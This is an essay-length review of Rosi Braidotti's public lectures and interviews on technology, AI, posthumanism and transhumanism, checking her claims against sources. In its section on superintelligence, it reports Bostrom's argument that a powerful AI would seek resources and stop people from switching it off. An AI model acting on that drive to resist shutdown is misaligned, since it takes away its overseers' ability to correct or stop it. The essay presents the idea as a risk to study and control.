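# Rosi Braidotti's public lectures and interviews on AI, technology and the posthuman

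## Who Rosi Braidotti is and what she means by the posthuman

Rosi Braidotti is a feminist philosopher, professor emerita at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, and one of the best-known theorists of "the posthuman". She grew up in north-eastern Italy and emigrated to Australia with her parents in 1970. According to the Enciclopedia delle donne, an Italian online encyclopedia of women, she started learning English on the forty-day voyage. The biography on her website says she earned a first degree at the Australian National University in 1978 and a doctorate in philosophy in Paris in 1981. In 1988 she took up the founding chair in Women's Studies at Utrecht, where she taught until she retired in 2022. In Paris she studied with Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher whose reading of Spinoza shaped most of what she has written since. Her main books on the posthuman are *The Posthuman* (2013),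 *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) and *Posthuman Feminism* (2022).

She also reaches a large public outside the university through regular appearances on *Otto e Mezzo*, an Italian television talk show that she says has more than 1.5 million viewers, and through short Instagram videos explaining her concepts. Interviewers ask her about robots, algorithms, artificial intelligence and the people who own them. Her answers assume a particular argument, and listeners who don't know it will misunderstand her. They may think, for instance, that she means cyborgs when she says that people today are already posthuman.

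### The argument behind the talks

Braidotti's argument starts from the word "human". She opened *The Posthuman* (2013) by remarking that not everyone can claim to have always been human, and that some people do not fully count as human even now. She means "human" in a social sense. Her book chapter *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016) describes the "Man" European thinkers had in mind as male, white, urban, heterosexual, part of a family, a speaker of the standard language and a full citizen of a recognised state. Women, colonised peoples and many others ranked lower because they differed from him. She uses "humanism" to mean the tradition that made this rational Man the standard for everyone.

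The history largely supports her, though she can be careless with it. In an interview with CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, she credits the Enlightenment with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The French declaration of 1789 would have been a better example, since the revolutionaries who proclaimed the rights of man did not give women the vote.

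A humanist can accept all this and still keep the ideal, concluding that lawmakers should include the people they wrongly left out. Braidotti knows this reply. She cites the critic Edward Said, who attacked European humanism in the name of a better humanism, and she grants in *The Posthuman* that her own commitments to social justice and human decency are fully compatible with the best humanist values. But she thinks the ideal depended on excluding people. She put this most plainly in 2021 on *The Good Robot*, a podcast about feminism and technology, in a conversation that Mackereth published as *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)*. She said there that humanists defined the human by contrast with everyone they excluded. Her example was Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the drawing of a perfectly proportioned male body inside a circle and a square, which she finds beautiful but a very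 odd emblem for all humanity. Her claim is much stronger than the claim that Europeans excluded people, and the exclusions alone do not prove it, because an ideal can have a shameful history and still be worth extending.

Braidotti also rejects anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand above other species and things. A thinker can reject humanism without rejecting anthropocentrism, or the reverse, and her essay *The Transversal Post Humanities in the 21st Century* gives examples of both. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who announced the "death of Man", remained in her view perfectly anthropocentric, while Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum defend animals with humanist values. Braidotti wants to give up both humanism and anthropocentrism. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2022) likewise describes her as replacing the supremacy of one species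 with "species egalitarianism".

Braidotti's case against human superiority draws on science and economics. Living matter organises itself, with or without human direction, and genetic engineering has blurred the line between what nature gives and what people make. Under what she calls advanced capitalism, companies profit from information about life itself, whether it comes from seeds, animal cells, human genomes or the profiles of Facebook users. The market has already stopped treating humans as special by making every living thing equally disposable. Braidotti therefore does not regard the end of anthropocentrism as good news in itself, and writes in the 2016 chapter that "the posthuman is not post-power."

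The scientific part of her answer, that humans and bacteria consist of the same self-organising matter, shows continuity between them but not equal worth. Her egalitarianism is an ethical commitment that the biology makes easier to hold but does not establish.

Braidotti uses "posthuman convergence" to describe the meeting of these two critiques at a time of very fast technological change and mass extinction. The Harvard Graduate School of Design, which interviewed her before a lecture in March 2019, summarised the pressures as the fourth industrial revolution (automation, data and biotechnology) and the sixth mass extinction. She insists that she is describing the present. She told CCCB Lab that the posthuman is only a marker for the stage people have reached, not science fiction, and added that she does not much like the word but has not found a better one. She worries that people can now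 edit genes but still think about themselves with centuries-old ideas of the human.

Braidotti's *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025) repeats her motto that "we" may be in this together, but "we" are not one and the same. She speaks of "we" because the ecological crisis and the new technologies reach everybody, but puts the word in quotation marks because people have long been ranked as more or less human and so are not reached equally.

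### Zoe, relations and affirmation

Three further terms are central to the constructive side of her thought. One is zoe, an ancient Greek word for life. In *The Amoderns*, a 2016 interview with Braidotti, the scholar Heather Davis contrasts it with bios, the other Greek word for life, which refers to its political, intelligent and talking side. Zoe is the vitality that continues regardless of what anyone reasons or wants. A heartbeat and the growth of mould on bread are examples of zoe, while a career is part of bios. Humans share zoe with all other living things, so Braidotti sees it as the natural starting point for an ethics that does not begin with Man.

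The idea is based on the monism of Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher who held that there is only one substance and that minds and bodies are both expressions of it. If monism is true, nature and culture cannot be separate orders of being, and neither can body and machine. On *The Good Robot*, Braidotti extended the term to "zoe, geo, techno-subjects", adding the earth and technology to life. She admitted that the longer version is a headache, but it lets her count an algorithm as part of what makes up a person without claiming that the algorithm is alive.

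A woman walks to work with earphones in and a map open on her phone. Bacteria in her gut are digesting her breakfast, and she is breathing traffic fumes. Her blood is slightly salty and her bones contain calcium. In a text for the Berggruen Institute, Braidotti draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis to describe these as traces of the sea and the soil. Software chooses and records the woman's route. For Braidotti, the body, the street and the software are all part of the subject who is walking, whereas the usual liberal picture is of an individual using tools. Braidotti told the Harvard interviewer that the self relates to a data grid that people are never really off. On the podcast she said that devices now sit in our ears and eyes, so nobody can mark where the human stops.

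Relational ethics starts from such ties rather than from the independent individual. An individualist ethicist would ask whether the woman agreed to the tracking, while a relational one would also ask who controls the map, how the traffic it redirects affects the neighbourhood, and whether the people who live there had a say.

Stefan Herbrechter, a cultural theorist who also calls himself a critical posthumanist, raises a fair objection to this. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, he disagrees with the "feminist new materialists", among whom he counts Braidotti, because he does not want to merge individuality with individualism. However entangled a creature is, it lives its life as a single body. The woman on her way to work depends on bacteria and satellites, but only she feels the pain in her feet. Braidotti does want to keep responsibility while dropping autonomy, and on the podcast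 she called that the punchline. She did not explain there who is responsible when a person, a company and software cause harm together.

Affirmative ethics is Braidotti's account of what to do with pain. The name misleads, and she often corrects it in interviews. "It's not about optimism and feeling good," she told Davis. Spinoza held that some passions reduce a person's power to act and others increase it, and that understanding the cause of a passion weakens it. Braidotti turns this into a practice in which people who have suffered an injury or a frustration first acknowledge it, then work out together what produced it, then use that knowledge to do something they could not do before. She compares the process to detoxification. In the 2016 chapter she lists some signs of it, which she says are not commandments: the work is collective, not for profit and experimental, and it joins theory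 to practice.

Braidotti herself raises a hard case for this practice. People whose ancestors were enslaved or colonised may reasonably ask why they should care about a crisis of humanity when humanity never included them. She told the Harvard interviewer that she respects and politically supports that response, but that her own work aims to build bridges. She distrusts a politics that unites people only by their wounds. A critic could answer that asking people to transform their pain is easier for a university professor than for someone in a detention camp. The list of marks also gives no rule for deciding between two groups when whatever increases the power of one reduces that of the other. It does explain why, when an interviewer brings up a technological danger, she usually grants the danger and then asks what people can do about it together.

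### Critical posthumanism, transhumanism and a confusing word

Critical posthumanists question who counted as human before they ask what comes next. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and some hope to leave the biological human behind altogether. If offered a brain implant, a transhumanist would ask whether it works and how soon people can have it, while Braidotti would ask who decides, who gets one and who pays for it. She described herself on *The Good Robot* as very much technophilic, but she objects to what she thinks is the transhumanist idea of the human, in which the brain needs faster hardware and Man is again the measure of all things.

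Both camps use the word "posthuman", which causes confusion, including for Braidotti herself. In the 2016 chapter she reports that the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford, rejected the term as a logical impossibility, and she cites Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation. But Bostrom uses the word freely in that paper to mean a civilisation with vastly more computing power than ours, and he treats such a future as an open possibility.

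Herbrechter proposes that posthumanism is a discourse, meaning everything that people say and assume on the subject, while the posthuman is a figure, like the cyborg or the android, onto which people project hopes and fears about themselves. The discourse can be about the posthuman as the creature supposed to come after us, in which case it includes transhumanism. It can also be thinking that comes after humanism, which doesn't require a new creature. Herbrechter takes this second approach. In his reading, "trans-" implies that we will get beyond the human, while "post-" leaves it unclear how far anyone has left it behind.

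In a footnote, he groups Braidotti with Donna Haraway, the American theorist of the cyborg, among writers who use the posthuman as a political figure for its subversive potential. But he later acknowledges that for Braidotti it plays "a more ontological role", meaning that it describes what some people actually are. Those whom humanists never considered fully human may already be posthuman, in a political rather than a technological sense.

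Her own words support both readings, and a third. She told CCCB Lab that post-humanism is an index of the current stage, which makes it a condition that everyone shares. In the 2016 chapter she writes that "we" are not posthuman, may always have been so, and may yet become it. She would defend these shifts in meaning as faithful to a subject still in the making, but they make her position hard to identify. In a talk she can move within a few sentences between a claim about marginalised people, a claim about the whole present age and a call to become something different, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

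### Transcripts, recordings and programme notes

The best evidence of Braidotti's exact words comes from English-language interviews in print, though some are closer to verbatim than others. The conversation with Davis is an edited transcript, CCCB Lab printed questions and answers, and the Harvard piece is an article with long quotations. *The Good Robot* has a full transcript of the first part of her conversation, but it is rougher than the others, with a gap where the transcriber missed a word and President Biden named as "John". Veronese (2016), in *Can the Humanities Become Post-human?*, and Academia Europaea's *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities* are also published interviews in English.

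Some lectures also exist as texts, which are more polished than speech. Braidotti gave her farewell lecture at Utrecht on 13 June 2022, posted a link to the video (Rosi Braidotti, 2022), and published the text in 2023 as *Valedictory lecture*. She also revised the transcript of a talk she gave in Rome in 2016 and published it as *Affirmative Ethics and Generative Life* (2019). These texts are good evidence of what she thinks but weaker evidence of what an audience heard.

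Much of the rest is in other languages. The *Interviews* list on Rosi Braidotti's website, which runs from 2018 to 2024, includes two interviews in the German weekly *Die Zeit*, others in the Dutch newspapers *Trouw* and *NRC*, and two Italian pieces. One of the Italian headlines, from June 2024, translates as "It will be technology that frees us". Newspapers choose their headlines, so this one alone is not evidence that she holds such a simple view.

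The record for 2025 and 2026 is thinner, although AI becomes a larger topic in those years. Utrecht University lists Braidotti's conversation with the artist Patricia Piccinini in February 2025 and her talk on the policy implications of affirmative ethics at a workshop in March. Rosi Braidotti's *Events* adds science-diplomacy summits in October of both years. These entries give titles and dates. The podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof provides audio, timestamps and programme notes in which the producers summarise her views on AI, Silicon Valley and democracy in their own words. Such notes are reliable on what a conversation covered but a poor guide to how strongly she put a point or what she conceded. Readers can check them against her 2025 essay on AI ethics.

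Readers can therefore be fairly confident about claims that recur across the English transcripts and her own essays. The wording of a programme note is weak evidence that she has changed her mind. The absence of a point from the English texts is even weaker evidence, because she may have made it many times on Italian television, where she reports having her largest audience.

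## 2013 to 2019: Technology in her talks and interviews after The Posthuman

Braidotti talked about technology constantly in the six years after *The Posthuman*, but very little about artificial intelligence. In her main interviews from 2014 and 2016, she discussed genes, seeds, drones, phones and the climate, but nobody asked her about AI and she never mentioned it by name. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it did not come up in either of the long interviews she gave that autumn. Her website lists other interviews from 2013 and 2014, some in Dutch and Slovene, so she may have said more about AI there. AI became a substantial topic only in March 2019, in a conversation about the future of Europe.

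### Drones, phones and the sonar of dolphins

On 1 July 2013 Braidotti gave *The Posthuman Predicament* (2013), subtitled "Affect, Power, Ethics", as the opening address at a conference on emotional geographies hosted by the University of Groningen. The university had invited papers on how people respond emotionally to climate change, financial crises and "digital revolutions". The talk circulates as a video. The best written account of her lectures from this time is *What is human about the Humanities today?* (Moelker, 2014), a listener's summary of a public lecture she gave in Middelburg in April 2014. Moelker's notes mention drones and the militarisation of society, then include the question of what to do about robotics and artificial intelligence, which may be Moelker's own. The only answer in the notes is that the humanities must help to steer such developments.

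Braidotti gave her fullest early statement on technology in an Italian-language interview, *Soggettività postumane. Conflitto e crisi nel cuore del presente* (Pigliaru, 2014). Pigliaru asked her about technology as a liberating force that conservatives try to claim for the traditional, self-centred subject. Braidotti refused to treat technology as simply a tool of domination, because Foucault had taught her that power never runs in one direction. In her view, the same technologies liberate people and kill them. She described drones, mobile phones, assisted fertilisation and the dead off Lampedusa, the Italian island near which many migrants have drowned, as aspects of the same thing, but did not explain how the drowned were linked to the phones. She did not oppose genetic modification in principle, and thought that laboratory meat might answer vegetarians' moral objections and help to feed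 China.

Later in the same interview she came close to what people now call AI ethics. She said Kantian morality cannot cope with drones or with computers that trade shares faster than any brain can follow, because their programming leaves no room for human intervention as we know it. She wondered whether programmers should write ethical questions into the algorithms that would slow the machines down and perhaps stop them working, a result few people who write about machine ethics hope for. But she lost faith in the idea almost at once, saying that moral tests are rather hypocritical when the real issues are geopolitical, as with Israeli drones in the occupied territories. Her point about Kantian morality holds for the trading software, but the armed drones of 2014 generally had human crews, and a person deciding whether to fire is the sort of agent Kant wrote about.

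In *Il postumano. La vita oltre l’individuo, oltre la specie, oltre la morte*, a May 2014 interview for a Swiss newspaper, Destefani also mentioned a drone, the one sent from Sicily against Muammar Gaddafi's car. But her questions were about what "posthuman" means and what values go with it, and Braidotti answered with examples from biology. Roboticists borrow the dog's sense of smell and the dolphin's sonar, so in Braidotti's view they have already stopped treating human faculties as the highest. She used the same example with Pigliaru, adding that the human body is rather antiquated equipment next to the bodies of other animals. She concludes that humans have no special rank, whereas a transhumanist could make the same comparison but would conclude that people need an upgrade.

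She also told Destefani that medicine, the media and ideas of beauty already run through our bodies, and asked what was natural about that. She says technology is part of what humans already are because the natural body that people want to protect from it does not exist. In *Borrowed Energy* (2014), an interview with the cultural theorist Timotheus Vermeulen, she described bodies as joined to media that each have their own logic, often a code or an algorithm. Vermeulen asked whether her interest in matter brought her close to the speculative realists, philosophers who try to think about the world apart from any human view of it. She replied that nobody can step outside the "slab of matter" they inhabit, and that the limits of our skin are the limits of our perception. So she thinks phones and medicine have changed what a human body is, but she does not support the idea that a mind could leave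 its body for a machine.

### Life and data as goods

Lisa Regan interviewed Braidotti in October 2016 for *Our Times Are Always Out of Joint* (Braidotti and Regan, 2017) and asked how people could counter advanced capitalism. Braidotti wanted them first to understand what it sells. She said that capital today is "knowledge about life forms—codes in biogenetics and in informatics".

She had told Pigliaru that capitalists used to profit by using living things up, but that once biologists could clone animals and copy genes, companies could also profit by reproducing life. She thinks the technological euphoria of the 1990s kept theorists from noticing the change. She groups genomes with Facebook profiles because both are information that somebody can copy and sell, and she says people are happy to hand their data to Mark Zuckerberg. She gave Regan the examples of Monsanto, the American seed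 company, and what the activist Vandana Shiva calls biopiracy, the patenting of plants and knowledge that local communities already had.

Braidotti usually began with biology in these answers. When Davis asked whether ecological pressure explained philosophers' new interest in matter, Braidotti discussed the life sciences, nanotechnology and wearable devices before turning to anxiety about the future.

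In 2019 Braidotti complained to Laurent Standaert, editor-in-chief of the *Green European Journal*, that if a colleague in the life sciences patents a new type of carrot, it becomes private property. European law excludes plant varieties from patents, but breeders can obtain a separate exclusive right to a new variety, so her complaint still holds. A bigger problem is that her theory groups two different businesses under the word "code", which doesn't help a government choose the right remedy for each. A seed company makes money by keeping others from using its seed without paying, while Facebook makes money by helping advertisers reach the people whose data it holds. A government that wanted to stop both abuses would need patent reform for the first and privacy law for the second.

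Braidotti is most troubled by the morality that accompanies this economy. The market no longer treats humans as special, but politicians and the Pope still preach old-fashioned human values. She told Pigliaru that this combination was a catastrophe, and that it works so well because everyone already understands the old morality.

### Why the humanities should study both

Braidotti wants the humanities to study technology and living matter together, because if profit comes from codes, scholars who read only books about human beings will miss how power works. She told Pigliaru that students who take a critical philosophical approach to new technologies now need at least a superficial knowledge of programming. When Davis asked where people could apply pressure to make universities more livable, Braidotti replied that universities are "miles and miles behind" in algorithmic culture, where hackers,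 bloggers and designers do the creative work. She wants humanities laboratories where researchers can invent concepts without having to show a profit.

In a 2016 interview, Veronese asked Braidotti what would keep people accountable for the world once they had given up humanism. Braidotti first distinguished herself from Jürgen Habermas and Francis Fukuyama, who in her account blame advanced technology for threatening the human. She said she shares their concern but is "less prone to panic". Her answer to the question was relational ethics. She also cited software studies, internet studies and game studies as evidence that the humanities are thriving outside the traditional departments.

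With Regan she was more practical. She argued that people cannot see the Anthropocene, the age in which humans have altered the planet, so they picture it through novels, disaster films and video games. Scholars of literature and culture understand how these depictions work, she said, and should be advising governments on sustainability, ageing and security. This is a good argument for putting literary scholars on climate projects, but it gives less support to her philosophy. She told Regan that scientists already know there is only one matter, self-organising and programmable, while people in the humanities still believe that culture constructs nature. Yet a biologist can edit a gene without holding any view on whether matter is intelligent, and most biologists would probably not call themselves Spinozists.

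### If people and tools form a continuum

Between August and October 2016, the curator Maria Hlavajova asked Braidotti about the continuum of nature and culture. In Braidotti and Hlavajova's *A Missing People*, Braidotti based her answer on Spinoza's monism, which allows no ontological difference between what is born and what is made. On this view, a thing's nature lies in its power to affect other things and be affected by them, which is as true of a digital network as of a river.

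This creates a problem for Braidotti, who criticises drones and seed companies. If a drone belongs to the same continuum as a dolphin, she can't object to it on the ground that machines are foreign to human nature, so she needs another reason.

She raised a version of this problem herself when Hlavajova asked how anyone can practise a politics of affirmation while racism is growing. She said the left has always suspected that monists end up accepting the world as it is, but replied that "accounting for a set of conditions does not mean accepting them". In her view, critics should find out how a situation came about and whose interests keep it going, then work together on alternatives. She had also insisted to Davis that monism does not mean that anything goes. It requires what she calls an ethology, a way of judging things by the forces and relations they involve. In the Harvard Graduate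 School of Design interview she gave a standard for these judgements, describing the ethical life as the pursuit of relations that increase our power to act.

So she can object to what a technology does and whom it serves, but not to its being artificial. This limit matters little, because artificiality would count against spectacles as much as against drones. Her objections to particular technologies are of this kind. She asked Standaert whether blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, should exist at all, since by one calculation it used as much electricity as Iceland. With the carrot, she objected to private ownership. A humanist could make both objections without drawing on Spinoza. Monism does make it easier to consider the harm to other species and the planet, as she did with bitcoin, but her objection to private profit comes from her socialism.

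### 2019: extinction, robots and the wish to live for ever

By March 2019, two years after her Tanner Lectures at Yale, Braidotti was regularly discussing technology and extinction together. *We were never considered fully human, so why should we care about this crisis?*, Shafaieh's (2019) Harvard interview with her, prints her answers without his questions. In his summary of her view, people will survive the "fourth Industrial Revolution" and the sixth mass extinction only if those on the margins and those in power work together, and they have no time for communities that "bask in apocalyptic melancholia". Her reason, he reports, is that dwelling on pain and vulnerability leaves people unable to act.

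She was just as impatient with anyone who wanted to abolish capitalism or technology, and called the idea "20th-century romanticism". She said nobody is going to give up computers and phones, although they pollute the earth. She argued that people are inside the system they oppose and have to look for room to negotiate, because capitalism bends but does not break. She had said the same about capitalism to Vermeulen in 2014 and to Davis and Regan in 2016. Her claim is hard to disprove, since she could describe any reform, however large, as capitalism bending.

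Her longest remarks on AI from these years appeared five days after the Harvard interview and were about work and the distribution of income. Standaert asked what progressives find hardest about technology, which is presented to workers as a threat and to citizens as a cure for everything. Braidotti suggested that readers who opposed technology should throw away their devices. They would find that they could not, because "they are not devices, they are us". She said artificial intelligence would replace millions of jobs. Citing an OECD forecast for 2030, she called on the European Union to redistribute income, retrain workers and block the monopolies of companies such as Facebook and Uber. Otherwise, she said, people who had lost their jobs would turn to the far right. She noted that Amazon and hospitals already relied on AI and robots for work ranging from logistics to surgery. Asked to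 describe Europe in 2049, she imagined people accepting robots as friends and co-workers because they had received a share of the income the machines produced.

Braidotti's hostility to transhumanism was fully formed by then, having hardened over five years. When Pigliaru asked her about "techno-utopianism" in 2014, she recalled the slightly naive transhumanism of films such as *Terminator*, with Arnold Schwarzenegger falling out of the sky. She gave the techno-utopians some credit for helping to fight technophobia on the left, and mentioned the movement's hopes of immortality only in passing. In 2016 she criticized Nick Bostrom by name, telling Regan that he was "analytically a posthumanist, normatively a total humanist". She meant that he accepts that science has displaced the human but still trusts classical scientific reason to manage what comes next. Bostrom would probably agree, since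 he presents transhumanism as an heir of the Enlightenment, and the description is damaging only to readers who already share her view of humanism.

In 2019 Braidotti made her objection to transhumanism political. She told Standaert of her "big disagreement with transhumanists, all the way from Oxford to Silicon Valley", who in her view put the posthuman in the future to avoid the present. Shafaieh adds, in his own words, that she disparages Silicon Valley's fantasies of immortality and of a perfect union between man and machine. Her argument behind this goes back at least to 2014, when she told Destefani that the survival of the species matters much more than that of the individual. At Harvard she spoke of "making friends with the impersonal necessity of death" and of living as a transient visitor who looks after the world for those who come later. A transhumanist could answer that people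 who expected to live for a thousand years would have a stronger reason to look after the planet, because they would live with the consequences.

Braidotti also asked Standaert who decides which people get to become "the superintelligent human". She criticised the Oxford transhumanists for wanting to improve people so that they could compete with machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was mainly about machines far more capable than any person, and the danger that nobody would be able to control them. Braidotti did not mention this danger, although it had made Bostrom famous.

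## 2020 to 2024: Good technology and the case against transhumanism

Braidotti gave her longest public account of robots and transhumanism on *The Good Robot*, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth's podcast. They released the conversation in two parts on 28 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Drage, who interviewed her, began with the question the hosts ask their guests: what is good technology, and is it even possible?

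Braidotti's short answer, in the transcript that Mackereth published, was that "good robots are possible, but some negotiations are necessary". Humans have always used sticks and stones to get by, she said, and other animals use tools too. She criticized her own side, the European left, which includes much of European feminism, for distrusting machines. She traced this distrust back to the Luddites and the threat that automation poses to workers, and she thinks feminists today are correcting it.

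### A friend and a threat

Braidotti thinks the negotiations are necessary because people whom others treat as less than human have reason to see the robot as both an ally and a threat. It can be their ally because it is not human either, and she finds such friendships in older feminist science fiction and in Afrofuturism, the speculative art and writing of Black authors. But the robot is also an instrument of advanced capitalism, and it could make their lives worse.

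She takes her friendly robots from novels, though, and her threatening ones from factories. She had gone further a few months earlier in an Australian podcast about friendship. Pursuit's *Finding friendship in art and algorithms* (2021) quotes her as saying that a friend can be an animal, a machine or a person, because "the nature of the relation" matters most. This follows from her relational ethics, but it leaves out what the robot contributes. Nikos Papastergiadis, a communications professor who appeared in the same episode, thought empathy was the essential part of friendship. A lonely person may feel a great deal for a companion robot that feels nothing in return, and the company that sells it can change its personality overnight.

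Reproductive technology was her better example of a machine that both frees people and serves a company. In the second half of the interview, released as a bonus episode of *The Good Robot*, she recalled that the feminist Shulamith Firestone had hoped around 1970 that artificial reproduction would free women as part of a revolution. The revolution never came, but Silicon Valley companies now cover embryo freezing in their health packages so that employees can have a career first and children later. Braidotti said that opposing this is "cute, but it's not helpful", and she wanted the technology to be free for everybody.

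Braidotti was less practical when Drage asked about data. Drage said that Facebook had offered its users 56 gender options in 2014 but sorted them back into male, female and other when it sold advertising. IBM had built a database of a million faces, each scored between male and female, and Drage wanted to know who decides what a fully male or fully female face looks like. This was the most specific question about AI in the conversation. Braidotti called it interesting and said that some people were working on it. She added that gender clinics had already thought in terms of a spectrum in the 1960s, then moved on to the culture wars and to the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. She did not give the answer her own theory suggests, which is that a scale with two ends still measures everyone against two standard types.

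### Her case against transhumanism

Braidotti starts by agreeing with the transhumanists that machines have overtaken us. She said that computers are faster than "our old neural system", and transhumanists conclude that the brain needs repair. She thinks people are changing quickly enough without help. She joked that anyone who has played a computer game against a four-year-old knows that the child belongs to a different species. She made the same claim about millennials in an Italian interview, and seems to mean it at least half seriously. But children get good at games through practice, which is not evolution. A transhumanist could also reply that even if children learn faster, that does nothing to close the gap with machines.

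She then repeated her 2016 point about Bostrom, that transhumanists give up human superiority but keep the old ideal of Man. Her evidence was the Vitruvian Man, which she said NASA sews onto its astronauts' spacesuits as the image of humanity in outer space. She is nearly right. The spacewalk patch derives from Leonardo's drawing but replaces the naked man with an astronaut in a suit, according to *NASA's Extravehicular Activity (EVA) insignia*, a forum thread that Cougar20 (2004) started. According to a book quoted in the thread, the designers made the figure androgynous because women walk in space too, but a NASA newsletter gives the patch's theme as "Extending the Dimensions of Man". Leonardo's own figure does appear on mission patches, including the one NASA (1990) described for the shuttle flight STS-40 and the one in NASA's *Expedition 37 Crew Insignia* (2012).

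The suits themselves would have been a better example for her than the patch, because they show engineers in practice treating a larger, usually male, body as standard. In March 2019 NASA had to change its plans for the first spacewalk by two women because it had only one upper torso ready in the size they both needed.

Neither example shows what transhumanists believe, because NASA is not a transhumanist organisation. Thomas (2024), *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a critical study of the movement, is a better source. Thomas reports that transhumanists, including Bostrom, typically claim descent from the Enlightenment, and that James Hughes, one of their leading thinkers, has called transhumanism "the Enlightenment on steroids". Braidotti's description of transhumanists is close to their own on this point.

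She then asked, "as a gay woman, as a radical, as a socialist", who decides, who gets to be enhanced, how and for what purpose. Transhumanists have answered these questions, though she did not mention it. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Nick Bostrom wrote that ideally everyone should have the chance to become posthuman, and that it would be worse if only a small elite did. In an earlier essay, he had suggested that governments could subsidise genetic enhancement or provide it free to the children of poor parents. Thomas describes a wing of the movement, which he calls techno-progressive and associates with Hughes, that wants the benefits to reach humanity at large. The other wing, more libertarian and often linked with Silicon Valley, stresses each person's right to upgrade. Braidotti treats Bostrom, Elon Musk and Silicon Valley as a single project and so overlooks the transhumanists who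 share some of her worries.

Braidotti's demands are closer to those of the transhumanists than her tone suggests. She told Drage that other people "are redesigning the human" and that she wanted to join the conversation on behalf of those who have never counted as fully human. She wanted feminists to have a say in "which model of enhancement we would take". She also cited disability activists who say they are differently able and want to be left alone. Transhumanists also defend a right to refuse modification, as well as a right to choose it.

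The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an improvement and who should decide. Thomas argues that the idea of enhancement depends on ranking people's capacities, and that transhumanists avoid this problem by leaving the decision to individuals. Braidotti would not accept this solution. If most parents in a city pay for a treatment that improves their children's memory, parents who refuse it will still have to send their children to the same schools and into the same job market, so a right to refuse doesn't help them much. This objection is stronger than the one about access, and free treatment for everyone would make it more pressing.

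### Mars, the moon and the record

Braidotti's last objection was that transhumanists plan for Mars while the earth runs out of resources. She saw a "logic of sacrifice" in treating the earth as an old model to trade in. She imagined a new political party, the Earthlings, whose members would stop mining the planet to death and take care of it, and another for people who wanted to leave their bodies behind. She called her own position "a posthumanist type of defence of the human". Although she has spent years criticising humanism, the phrase makes sense if the human she is defending is an animal that needs air and water.

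Her facts about space are unreliable. She said that Musk considers the earth exhausted and feels responsible for fetching resources from elsewhere. But in his 2017 article on making humans a multi-planetary species, Musk argues that some catastrophe will eventually wipe out people who stay on one planet. A critic can still object to his plan as expensive insurance against extinction, rather than as a search for resources.

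She also told Drage that President Trump had passed a new international law allowing companies to mine other planets, and that President Biden had confirmed it. The law in question is an American statute, not an international one, and Barack Obama signed it in 2015. It lets US citizens own and sell what they extract in space. Trump issued an executive order supporting such mining in 2020, and that year the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, which Biden's government kept. The accords are non-binding, and their signatories accept that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Braidotti was therefore right that governments were moving to allow private mining, despite her errors about the law.

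Braidotti expected the "first human colony on the moon" by 2026, but nobody had planned one for that year. When the podcast came out, NASA was aiming to land two astronauts in 2024 for about a week. As of December 2026, nobody lives on the moon. She may have been thinking of Musk, who had said in December 2020 that he was confident of sending people to Mars by 2026. She had better grounds for saying that the travellers would be a man and a woman, since NASA had promoted its landing as one for "the first woman and the next man". She saw this as a return to the traditional couple, while NASA presented it as a step towards equality, because all twelve people who had walked on the moon were men.

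In the bonus episode, she credited capitalism with an equal opportunity programme in space that opened 26 astronaut positions to women, disabled people and others. The number matches a 2021 recruitment round by the European Space Agency, a public body that took applications from men too. The mistake matters a little because she was urging feminists to intervene, and public agencies are accountable to governments.

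### How she handles superintelligence

Braidotti brought up superintelligence without being asked by Drage. She mentioned it while describing human enhancement and dismissed it within a sentence as one of several "grandiose projects". She again acknowledged that machines are faster and that some kind of evolution is under way, then turned to who decides and then to the state of the planet. As with Standaert in 2019, she did not consider whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

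This omission makes her reading of Bostrom unfair. She had been just as brisk with him in *Attivarsi aspettando che la tempesta passi*, a conversation with the Italian philosopher Leonardo Caffo. It probably dates from 2019, since the biographical note to Ferrando's *Riflessioni aperte sul postumanesimo filosofico*, in the same journal, lists a 2019 book as forthcoming. There she said that the posthuman goes in exactly the opposite direction to Bostrom, and described his theory of superintelligence as one of robotics and uncritical enhancement. A footnote cites the Italian edition of *Superintelligence*, but "uncritical" is the wrong word for that book. Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a pointless one. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach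 the goal otherwise. He concludes that people need to work out how to control such a machine before they build one. He also doubts that brain implants would let humans keep pace. Braidotti attributes to transhumanists in general a plan to merge with the machines in order to keep up, but this is much closer to Musk's reason for founding the implant company Neuralink than to Bostrom's view.

Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, so it is fair to call him a transhumanist, although Thomas notes that he has recently been ambivalent about the word. Describing his values as wholly humanist is less fair, because *Transhumanist Values* includes concern for the well-being of all sentient creatures, including animals.

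Braidotti could criticise the central proposal of Bostrom's book, but she would first have to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Bostrom proposes that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Braidotti could ask who counts as humanity, and whose ideals the engineers would treat as widely shared. Bostrom discusses at length how hard it is to choose values for a machine, but Braidotti's history of the word "human" gives a reason to distrust any answer that a few laboratories reach by themselves.

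She is even harder on James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to keep the earth habitable. She called his *Novacene* (2019) a beautiful book. In her summary of it, the future belongs to cyborgs and robots, and our only chance is that they will take pity on us. She added that the environment was "fundamentally missing".

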